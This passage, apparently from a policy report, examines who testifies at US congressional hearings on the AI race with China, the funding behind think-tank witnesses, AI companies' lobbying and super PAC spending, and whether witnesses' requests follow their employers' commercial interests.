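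How witnesses are classified affects the counts almost as much as the title rule does. The table counts the Georgetown center as a university because it is part of one, and Leach also classifies its witness as academic. In practice the center works as a think tank, and classifying it that way would leave the nine hearings without any university witness. AI Now could count as civil society. The broader group of 13 hearings had one computer science professor, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, while Leach's six had Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on a single panel. The two sets of hearings had different subjects and different parties in charge, so this does not prove that Congress has lost interest in scientists. But members who ask about the race mostly hear from policy specialists and executives.

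Hearings on the AI race with China are a small part of Congress's work on AI. The House Education and Workforce Committee and its subcommittees held six hearings between January and April 2026 under the title "Building an AI-Ready America", on subjects such as teaching and workplace safety. Even the Select Committee lists only one hearing with AI in its title among its ten between July 2025 and September 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP's *Hearings*). The others covered subjects such as minerals, medicines, cars and Taiwan.

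Selecting hearings by title misses talk of an AI race at hearings with neutral names. At the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the chairwoman, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, opened by saying that the country was "in a race for leadership in AI". Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, said American companies were leading the race but could still lose it. The senior Democrat, Shontel Brown, also warned about Chinese ambitions and asked for worker retraining and protection from scams.

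Members of Congress can also put arguments in the hearing record from organisations that aren't testifying, though they can't question those organisations as they would a witness. At the April 2025 Judiciary hearing, Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, submitted an AI Now article on the US–China AI race, and a Republican colleague submitted letters from three technology trade groups.

### The same people, under different labels

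Committees invite some experts repeatedly. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute testified at three House hearings on AI within three months in 2025, on competition with China, federal versus state regulation and the government's own use of AI (R Street Institute). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) spoke about DeepSeek in April 2025 and about American AI leadership that December. Toner appeared at Leach's sixth hearing in 2024, at the trade secrets hearing in 2025 and at "Stealth Stealing" in April 2026, by which time she was the Georgetown center's interim executive director (NTD's *Senate Hearing Examines China's Ongoing Theft of US Innovation* (2026)).

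Committees hear repeatedly from the same people and institutions because staff have little time and prefer witnesses who answer questions clearly. A fellow whose institution has already sent witnesses to a committee is also easier to find than a professor who has never been to Washington. The 24 appearances therefore represent fewer than 24 independent opinions.

A witness's listed affiliation can also leave out an employer. Tarun Chhabra was Anthropic's head of national security when he testified in December 2025, but the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, announced him as "Hoover Institution fellow Tarun Chhabra". Both descriptions are accurate, but this count lists him under a company, while a count based on Hoover's announcement would list him under a think tank. The Foreign Affairs Committee listed Matt Pottinger by his former White House job, so his current affiliation had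 to come from his think tank's website. Nobody checks these descriptions for consistency, so any count of affiliations, including this one, partly reflects how witnesses prefer to describe themselves and how committees prefer to describe them.

### Money one step removed

Members of Congress can see a witness's commercial stake more easily when she is a company executive than when she represents a trade association. Fabrizio said she represented over 1,200 companies, more than 80% of them start-ups or small and mid-sized businesses, and she defended a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws by describing the burden on a start-up. The association's large companies would also benefit from the pause. She did not say in her testimony how much of the association's income each company provided, which would help Congress judge whose request the pause was.

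Think tank donors usually support the institution or a programme rather than a particular witness, and the researcher may never have met them. Think tanks supply more witnesses on the AI race than any other group, so their donors account for much of the funding behind the testimony.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has the widest reach among these funders. It put up $55 million to start the Georgetown center in 2019 and has also supported the Institute for Progress, whose Tim Fist testified about DeepSeek. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also has a stake in the field. Anthropic named him among its investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic, which gains from chip controls, therefore shared an early backer with a research center whose alumni helped write them. The Georgetown grant can't have been made to benefit Anthropic, because it came two years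 before the company existed. But a later interest is possible, and Moskovitz's investment makes his philanthropy less obviously disinterested.

Eric Schmidt invested in the same funding round. He testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025 as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded and funds, so the count includes him under think tanks. He had investments in the industry whose power supply he was discussing.

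Established institutions take corporate money too. Kyle Chan of Brookings testified in April 2026, and Nicol Turner Lee, also of Brookings, testified at the September 2025 Oversight hearing. Brookings has named Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors in disclosures attached to its technology research. *Turner Lee Oversight Testimony* (2025) describes Brookings as "committed to evidence-based, nonpartisan research". Allen's center at CSIS is named after Romesh Wadhwani, whose company sells AI software to businesses and whose foundation supports the center.

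None of this would have to appear on the House disclosure form, which would have shown Schmidt's chairmanship but not a shareholding. The three witnesses at the April 2026 Select Committee hearing all came from think tanks, so members had no official way to learn which companies or foundations funded their work. At the Senate Banking hearing two months later, which also had three think-tank witnesses, there was no disclosure form. Voluntary donor lists fill some of the gap, but they tend to group gifts into broad bands. Think tanks that publish no list also look cleaner than those that publish one, so a reader who checks only public lists will be hardest on the most open think tanks.

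### What a funding link proves

A funding link shows that a donor thought an institution worth supporting, not that the donor changed what a witness said. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a researcher and a funder can share a view for years without either influencing the other. Better evidence of influence would be a position that changed after a grant, or a consistent difference between funded witnesses and similar people without the funding. Nobody has published that comparison for AI hearings.

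Some cases suggest that funding does not simply determine a think tank's positions. Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, but a Brookings commentary opposed it. Democrats chose Turner Lee of Brookings as the minority witness at a hearing where the trade association on the panel wanted state laws suspended, so money from technology companies did not make Brookings unacceptable to members who wanted stricter rules.

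I think funding matters more in deciding who is available to testify. The $55 million paid for a staff who could explain semiconductors to Congress years before most members had heard of export controls on chips, and for the policy papers that committee staff read when they looked for witnesses. This affects hearings even when every researcher is honest and no donor alters a sentence. Had somebody spent the same amount on specialists in AI's effects on wages, committee staff might have a longer list of people to call about wages. Even if disclosure forms named private donors, someone would have to compile the forms across many hearings to see this effect.

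Critics of the race argument should face the same questions about who funds them and what those funders gain. AI Now, which opposes large technology companies, also depends on funders, who presumably like its conclusions. A foundation that wants tighter regulation benefits when a grantee testifies in favor of it, though the benefit is not revenue.

### Careers that cross

Job changes are easier to document than influence, and people have moved in several directions among government, research centers and funders. Jason Matheny was the Georgetown center's founding director before he planned the October 2022 chip controls with Chhabra, and he later became president of RAND, which has also received Open Philanthropy money. Chhabra was a senior fellow at the Georgetown center before he joined the White House. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined the center, and she sat on OpenAI's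 board until the dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

The members of this small network shared an outlook on China and compute before any of them testified for a company. One possible explanation is that people who believe chips decide the race write controls in government and then join the AI developer that agrees with them. Another is that people come to value a policy more once their employer profits from it. Chhabra held his view before he joined the company, so the company probably didn't give it to him, but his salary may have made him less willing to reconsider it.

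Security specialists outside this network have similar histories. Allen, like Mark Beall, came from the Pentagon, where he worked on AI strategy. David Turk, the Columbia fellow, defended federal support for clean power, which his own department had administered. Two of AI Now's leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden before testifying for stricter oversight of technology companies. The critics, too, defend the approach of the administration they served.

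Thierer, by contrast, stayed at free-market institutions. Obernolte introduced him as a former president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation who had spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. Thierer told the DeepSeek hearing that ten months earlier he had thought America was lucky not to face a surprise from China, and that his "worst fears" had since come true. He and his employers were arguing for light regulation of technology long before DeepSeek existed. Competition with China gave him a more urgent reason for the same position, which may be why he could testify on three AI subjects in three months.

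Readers can reconstruct most of these careers from the CVs that House witnesses file, but the CVs don't name the donors who fund the witnesses' employers.

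## What lobbying reports and campaign money show

Besides testifying, companies can try to influence Congress by lobbying and by spending money on elections. Lobbying reports and election filings show fairly well how much they spend, and some lobbying reports name the bills a company cares about, but companies don't have to give their reasons in either. The argument about China is easier to find in the advertisements the money pays for.

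### One Nvidia report, line by line

Nvidia filed its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 on April 20. The form names Nvidia as both registrant and client because it covers lobbying by the company's own staff. Outside firms that lobby for Nvidia file separate reports with Nvidia as the client. One of these, released by the U.S. Senate (2026), shows a firm earning $120,000 from Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025.

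Nvidia reported $1,290,000 in lobbying expenses. The letter C beside the amount means that Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, one of three accounting methods the form allows. That definition also covers state lobbying, so the total is not strictly comparable with that of a company using the lobbying law's definition, which covers only federal work.

Nvidia lobbied under five issue codes, the form's subject categories. It contacted both the House and the Senate under each of them.

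| Issue code | Nvidia's description | Bills named | Other offices contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Semiconductor trade policy, AI, export controls | Chip Security Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, Remote Access Security Act, 2027 defence bill | Commerce, Treasury, National Security Council, National Economic Council, White House science office |
| Energy | AI, quantum computing, energy | None | Energy Department, White House science office |
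| Labour and antitrust | AI, competition policy, workforce, research | None | Commerce, National Economic Council, White House science office |
| Computer industry | Chip design and manufacturing, AI | None | Commerce, National Security Council, National Economic Council, White House science office |
| Defence | Chip design and manufacturing, AI | None | Defense Department |

Only the trade entry names bills, and all of them except the defence bill concern who may buy or use American chips. It also lists the regulations the Commerce Department uses to run export controls. This fits Huang's public statements, in which he talks most about the rules on foreign sales.

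The same five lobbyists appear under every issue code, so a reader can't tell who worked on chips and who worked on energy. Four of them list earlier government jobs, two under Republicans and two under Democrats. Zachary Isakowitz was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. Stewart Barber worked in the trade representative's office and in Trump's first White House. Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Doris Matsui. David Shahoulian worked for the House Judiciary Committee's Democrats and Biden's Homeland Security Department.

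Huang is not on the list, although he personally argues much of Nvidia's case. The law counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying, which few chief executives do.

The report does not mention China and, like every LD-2, does not show which side the company took on any bill.

### Who spends most, and whose spending grew

By February 2026, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), published by the consumer group Public Citizen. The largest technology companies had big lobbying operations before the AI boom, and their lobbying totals have changed little since early 2025. The AI developers started with almost nothing. The table compares figures for one quarter of 2025 with the most recent comparable figures from 2026.

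| Company | 2025 quarter | 2026 quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $8.0 million (first) | $5.9 million (third) | −26% |
| Amazon | $4.5 million (second) | $4.4 million (first) | −2% |
| Google | $3.2 million (second) | $3.6 million (second) | +12% |
| Microsoft | $2.4 million (fourth) | $3.0 million (second) | +25% |
| Nvidia | $0.8 million (average of first and second) | $1.25 million (second) | +60% |
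| OpenAI | $0.56 million (first) | $1.2 million (second) | +114% |
| Anthropic | $0.36 million (first) | $1.97 million (second) | +447% |

The 2025 figures for Meta, Amazon and Google come from Axios (2025), and Microsoft's come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Nvidia's average is based on Legis1's figure of $3.46 million for the first nine months of 2025, including $1.9 million in the third quarter. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon's for 2026. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), except Google's, which comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Issue One campaigns against money in politics. Meta's latest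 figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta's fall looks steeper than it was because its spending was unusually high in the first quarter of 2025. It spent $5.8 million in the second quarter.

AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave are harder to compare. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reported that AMD raised its budget in 2025, while Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less than in 2024. AMD then kept its spending steady in early 2026.

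Anthropic's lobbying spending rose fastest. Axios links the company's record spending in the first quarter of 2026 to its dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models, and its lobbying report for that quarter lists defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" among its subjects. But the dispute can't explain the whole increase, because Anthropic had already spent $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly three times what it spent at the start of that year. The subjects it lobbied on that quarter included the GAIN AI Act, the bill to put American chip buyers first, and the export-control bureau, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

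Nvidia's spending peaked in the same quarter, after Washington had blocked its H20 sales and while the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act. It fell to $1.4 million in the fourth quarter, when Congress left the act out of the defence bill, and has declined gradually since.

This outcome is a reason not to treat lobbying totals as a measure of influence. Amazon and Microsoft supported the act, and their side lost even though they together spent $7 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter, five times as much as Nvidia. Most of that money probably went to other subjects. In one quarter of 2025, Amazon's list of lobbying subjects included satellites, taxes, music licensing and telehealth.

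Lobbying totals also differ by source. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the reporting arm of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reported income to the companies' own totals. If so, it may have counted some money twice, because a company's own total is supposed to include what it pays those firms.

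The lobbying figures for Google also differ between sources. For the second quarter of 2026, Stan reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet owns other companies that can file their own reports, which might explain some of the gap.

Issue One points out that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. POGO puts the three companies' combined lobbying spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

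### Matching the reports to the requests

Export controls are the easiest of the witnesses' requests to find in lobbying reports because companies name the bills. Nvidia listed three of the six bills that David Feith asked senators to pass, and AMD listed the Chip Security Act in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic also listed export controls, which Jack Clark and Tarun Chhabra asked Congress to tighten in their testimony. The reports don't show which side a company took. Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions are known only because both companies stated them elsewhere, and AMD's position on the GAIN AI Act is unclear.

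Anthropic's lobbying reports for early 2026 list procurement and "supply chain risk." Clark had asked Congress to make it easier for agencies to buy AI. By 2026 the company was also trying to protect its right to limit how the Pentagon used the AI it had bought.

Energy and permits also appear in the lobbying reports, in vaguer terms. Anthropic listed energy infrastructure and permitting, and OpenAI listed infrastructure. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members need energy and permits, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier.

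The hardest request to trace is preemption, a federal law that would override state rules on AI. Nvidia's report does not mention it, and companies can lobby on it under a heading as broad as "artificial intelligence". For example, OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 lists only artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright under the computer-industry code (U.S. Senate, *LD-2 Disclosure Form*, 2026).

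The record of an earlier lobbying engagement for OpenAI is more specific. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills, including John Thune's on AI accountability and Ted Lieu's on federal risk management. These were safety provisions, or close to them, and the filing shows that OpenAI was paying attention to them in 2023 and 2024. It is unclear whether OpenAI wanted them passed, amended or dropped. Another of the four, on computing resources for researchers, came from Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat whose former senior policy adviser, Tony Samp, was one of OpenAI's lobbyists.

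### Influence that needs no report

Advice the government asks for is mostly exempt from lobbying disclosure. Mark Zuckerberg, the Oracle chairman Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen sit with Huang on a White House advisory council, where they can discuss policy without a lobbyist present. Issue One also writes that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Such access affects the hearing record, because readers of transcripts can't easily see who avoided testifying.

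Gifts can be traced, but they don't appear in the lobbying totals. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife together gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee.

Companies also seek influence by funding advocacy groups. Meta has funded the American Edge Project, which was citing China as a reason not to impose new rules on American technology companies before ChatGPT existed, when antitrust was the main worry. The group advertises under its own name, so Meta's lobbying total, already the largest in the table, probably understates what the company spends on persuasion.

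### Leading the Future and its videos about China

The biggest sums went into elections. AI super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is more than twice what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in almost three years.

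Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Brockman and his wife are among its large donors, and that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had paid for the website that said California's safety bill would let China take the lead. Requests for preemption are hard to find in lobbying reports, but preemption is this network's stated purpose.

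The network's advertisements did not always mention AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate. The ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination. The network evidently thought that Republican primary voters would care more about China than about AI policy. The ad repeated the companies' argument to Congress but left out their policy request, so viewers could not have known from it that the sponsor wanted to override state law.

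Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the network, ran a campaign that paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relies on a WIRED investigation. The organisers encouraged the influencers to talk about threats to jobs, personal data and national security, and reportedly offered $5,000 a video.

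The paid influencer campaign is stronger evidence that company interests drive the race framing than most of the hearing record. Senators and chief executives who talk about the AI race may believe in it. Influencers paid to warn about China may believe the warning too, but the message and its timing came from the people paying them. This doesn't show that the campaign reached many people or changed any votes in Congress.

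Super PACs must name their donors in federal filings, but nonprofits like Build American AI generally do not have to do so publicly. A voter who saw one of the videos would have had to find the group's connection to Leading the Future to learn who was behind it.

### The money for regulation

Public First, the second network, supports tighter rules than Leading the Future does, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

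Anthropic announced its support publicly and stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections. The condition matters less than it appears to, because money for advocacy frees a group's other donations for campaigns. Anthropic could also meet the rules Public First wants more easily than most of its rivals could. Still, the network is evidence that AI companies don't all fund the same policies, since one of the largest has paid for advocacy of rules that would also bind itself.

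The two networks spent on opposite sides of the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count from federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both networks, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

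Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim Bores's defeat as a victory, but the result is weak evidence about whether voters in the district wanted lighter rules. Any legislator considering a safety bill now knows that it can bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and that the industry's opponents may spend more in response.

### The November results

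After the New York primary, the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing a candidate who is going to win anyway earns some goodwill and improves the network's win record. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had already used this method.

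The network's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two super PACs linked to it spent to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million in spending by the crypto and AI industries and found that most of the money in competitive races supported losing candidates.

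Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That overstates its success, given the loss in New York and the defeats of Republicans it backed. The Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

Opposition to data centres is better evidence of what voters thought about the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that this opposition helped shape key races, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. Executives had told Congress that each month of delay in building data centres lost ground to a rival. Either this argument didn't reach these voters or it didn't outweigh local concerns such as electricity bills.

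Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left.

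## Does race framing follow commercial stakes?

Companies spend heavily on lobbying and elections, but the totals don't show whether money affects how witnesses argue about China. Finding out requires comparing witnesses who stand to gain from a policy with witnesses who don't. The framing hypothesis is that witnesses with a commercial stake use race framing more than others do. The ask hypothesis is that they use it to ask for policies that serve that stake. The ask hypothesis could be true even if the framing hypothesis is false, because all witnesses might talk about winning while each company uses the idea to ask for what it already wanted.

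For companies, existing testimony supports the ask hypothesis fairly well. It can't test the framing hypothesis.

### Thirteen witnesses compared

The table covers 13 people who testified in 2025 or 2026. The last column covers only the employer's revenue and costs, and a request can make money for the employer and still be good policy.

| Witness | Employer | Employer's stake | Version of the race | Main policy ask | Does it pay the employer? |
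|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Needs data centres and power | AGI | Faster permits, light federal rules | Yes |
| Lisa Su | AMD | Sells chips at home and abroad | Diffusion | Open standards, wider exports | Yes |
| Michael Intrator | CoreWeave | Rents out compute | Not specific | Faster permits, stable rules | Yes |
| Brad Smith | Microsoft | Sells cloud services worldwide | Diffusion | Faster permits, no numerical caps on chip exports | Yes |
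| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Sells chips, and wants to sell more in China | Diffusion | Permission to sell older chips abroad | Yes |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | Buys compute, competes with Chinese models | AGI | Tighter chip controls, federal testing, more government use of AI | Mostly |
| Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic | Same as Clark's | AGI, diffusion and adoption | No H200 sales to China, limits on Chinese companies' access to American models | Partly, since the access limits cost sales |
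| Adam Thierer | R Street Institute | None known | Not specific | Light regulation | No known gain |
| Thomas Mahnken | Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | None known | Mainly military | Export controls alongside other measures | No known gain |
| Mark Beall | AI Policy Network | None known | All three | Export controls, a programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI | No known gain |
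| Matt Pottinger | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | None known | AGI and military | Reversal of the H200 decision | No known gain |
| David Feith | Hudson Institute | None known | Military and diffusion | Six export-control bills | No known gain |
| Kyle Chan | Brookings | Technology companies among its donors | Several at once | Faster grid approvals, support for open models | Not directly |

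The think-tank entries are the least certain, because House witnesses need not disclose private donors and donations are only one kind of link. For example, Brad Smith of Microsoft sits on the board of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), as CSIS notes in *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). Gregory Allen of CSIS testified beside Chhabra in December 2025 and told senators that the think tank takes no policy positions, so the views were his own. Careful readers could disagree about whether to record Allen's stake as "none" or "indirect".

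### Nearly everyone talks about the race

All 13 witnesses used race framing in some form, including those with nothing to sell. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, told members that the outcome "will determine the shape of the global political order". Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, warned a hearing on American leadership that the country's AI innovators were "getting squeezed". Since every witness used the framing, company witnesses were no more likely to use it than the others. That doesn't mean a commercial stake has no effect, because the committees had asked both groups to talk about the race.

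A week before its June 2025 hearing, the House Select Committee on China announced that it would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes "in the race for AI leadership" (*Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). A witness who thought there was no such race would have had to begin by disputing the hearing's premise. The framing is also common outside hearings. Abiri describes it as the prevailing view in government, in civil society and in both parties.

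Witnesses and chairmen sometimes use the same words. Near the start of the Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing, its chairman, Ted Cruz, said, "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st century global order." Seven months later, Chhabra began a longer sentence in his written statement for Anthropic with the same words, apart from a hyphen. Both men may have taken them from somebody else. But a count of race talk by company witnesses would attribute the words to Anthropic, although Cruz had already used them.

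Testing whether race framing follows commercial stakes requires hearings where witnesses could easily have left China out. The six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Rachel Leach studied in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* come closer to this, and company witnesses there differed in their framing. William Dally of Nvidia wanted senators to weigh security against "preserving the U.S. lead", while the remarks she quotes from Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery were about innovation. But Leach coded the testimony by herself, reported no score for agreement with a second reader, and didn't count how often each group used race framing.

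Recording who brought up China would also help. A company that brings up China unprompted in a request about copyright, as OpenAI did in 2025, gives better evidence that race framing follows commercial stakes than a witness who answers a chairman's question about which country is winning.

### What each witness asks for

The ask hypothesis fits the same 13 people better. Each of the seven company witnesses made a main request that would, at least in part, raise their employer's revenue or cut its costs. None of the other six asked for anything that would clearly bring money to their own institution.

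Seven out of seven is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Faster permits would have benefited the employers of Altman, Intrator and Smith alike, so we can learn little from a request for permits about whose interest it served. Huang and Chhabra, however, each asked Congress for something that would hurt the other's company. Most of the evidence for the ask hypothesis therefore comes from the few requests that help one company and hurt another, and those are mainly about chips.

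Huang and Chhabra both started from the premise that America is in an AI race. Huang wrote in December 2026 that there were "earnest policy debates on how America can win the AI race", and Chhabra had told senators a year earlier that "the race is ours to lose". But Huang wanted to sell older chips abroad, while Chhabra wanted to keep the H200 from China. Chhabra has been fairly open about the commercial side of his position. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a ChinaTalk interview, he said American hardware should not power Chinese data centres, "either to help them reach the frontier or to compete with U.S. companies".

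All four companies with a known position on the GAIN AI Act, the 2025 bill to put American chip buyers first, took the side you would expect from their commercial interests. If each had chosen by coin toss, that would have happened one time in 16. This figure is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. Amazon and Microsoft are in much the same business, so the four cases are not really independent, and the true chance of a coincidence is higher.

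People who don't work for AI companies can also make opposite requests. Before any witness spoke at the same May 2025 hearing, Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, both said they wanted to beat China. Cruz asked for a light touch and mocked government "guidance documents". Cantwell said "I am all for winning" and asked for more research funding and for bills on technical standards. Party explains their disagreement at least as well as money does. Both also had local interests, as Cruz praised new data centres in Texas and Cantwell welcomed Microsoft as a company from her own region.

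In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former White House official with no product to sell, rejected Nvidia's favourite measure of success, a high American share of China's chip market, for much the same reason as Chhabra. Of the six witnesses in the table who did not represent a company, four wanted export controls on chips, and none is listed as asking Congress to let China buy advanced ones. A position deserves more suspicion when only its beneficiaries defend it. But the chairmen of the House committees that heard Mahnken, Beall and Pottinger were choosing panels for hearings about the Chinese Communist Party, so they may not have invited people who favour the sales.

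### When the stake changes, and when the request costs money

Comparing a company with its own past is better than comparing it with another company, since much else about it stays the same. OpenAI moved from proposing licences in 2023 to opposing prior approval in 2025, as it grew and came to depend on frequent releases. At the 2025 hearing, Cantwell also asked the four executives whether the country needed NIST, the government's standards agency, to support the development of AI standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, and Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Standards for AI models would affect OpenAI more directly than a chip designer or a company that rents out compute. But they would also affect Microsoft, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain why Altman answered differently.

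Anthropic's stake in export controls changed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department temporarily applied them to the company's two most powerful models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic still wants Congress to restrict chip sales, though its support for export controls should have weakened if its views simply followed its stake. Clark had also asked for controls on some model weights a year before the Commerce decision. This is only mild evidence of conviction, because a company can dislike limits on its own product and still profit from limits on a rival's access to chips.

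Nvidia is the reverse case, because its argument changed while its commercial stake stayed the same. By December 2026 the smuggling scandal had made it awkward to warn senators about Huawei, and Huang left that warning out but still asked to sell older chips. His request seems to have followed Nvidia's interests more closely than the argument he gave for it.

Requests that would cost the employer money are the best evidence against the ask hypothesis, and there are few of them. Chhabra asked for limits on Chinese companies' access to American models, which would cost the whole industry sales, though Anthropic had already given up some of those sales. He also wrote that AI infrastructure should not come "at the unfair expense of American families and small businesses", which could raise power bills for Anthropic, a heavy user of electricity. But he wrote this in his assessment of China's energy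 advantage, not in his four recommendations.

### Other ways to explain the match

Chairs may choose witnesses who agree with them, and the kind of witness they want also depends on the hearing's purpose. Ban, Park and You found in *How Are Politicians Informed?* that committees rely more on think tanks, universities and officials when a hearing has no bill attached, and more on trade associations and unions when it has one. A chairman who wants light regulation could therefore assemble a panel whose requests all match commercial stakes, even if no company has changed its position.

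This explanation probably accounts for much of the shared framing but fewer of the requests. Su, Intrator and Smith backed a role for NIST at a hearing where Cruz had just complained that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism". Not all company witnesses are there to please the chairman, either. Tim Scott opened the December 2026 hearing with "Losing this race is not an option", according to Hendrix's transcript, and spent much of the rest of his statement warning Huang about the consequences of breaking the law.

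People may also join companies they already agree with, as Chhabra may have done when he went from the White House to Anthropic. The U.S.-China Commission (USCC) biography *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026) also lists jobs as a speechwriter for a defence secretary and as head of a Brookings project on international order. In his Senate statement he criticised the administration he had served, writing that it "did not take action that was decisive or rapid enough". If people choose employers this way, their requests to Congress would still match their companies' commercial stakes, but their views would have come first. This can't explain Altman, who changed his position while running the same company.

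The last explanation is that the people with expertise also tend to have a commercial interest. Ban, Park and You (2025) point out in *How Congress Gathers Information* that members of Congress are not experts on most of what they legislate about and depend on outsiders. The people who know how long a power connection takes mostly work for companies that are waiting for one. Even if every witness is honest, their requests will match their employers' interests, because each of them has spent years looking at one company's problems. The way to check a claim is to see whether someone without the stake reaches the same conclusion. Anthropic's 2025 estimate that Chinese models lagged by about six months passes that check, since government testers later reached similar figures.

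### Research on interests and evidence

No published study measures race framing against commercial stakes across AI hearings. The closest work on how interests shape what government hears is about federal agencies. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 written comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, extracted every source the comments cited, and compared commenters by type.

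Earlier researchers had warned that companies could use technical information to gain an advantage over regulators, but the comments offered little evidence of this. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited laws and government documents much more often than the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms make claims and leave their associations to document them. But a citation doesn't make a claim independent. Flynn's figure for Chinese electricity, for example, came from an OpenAI letter.

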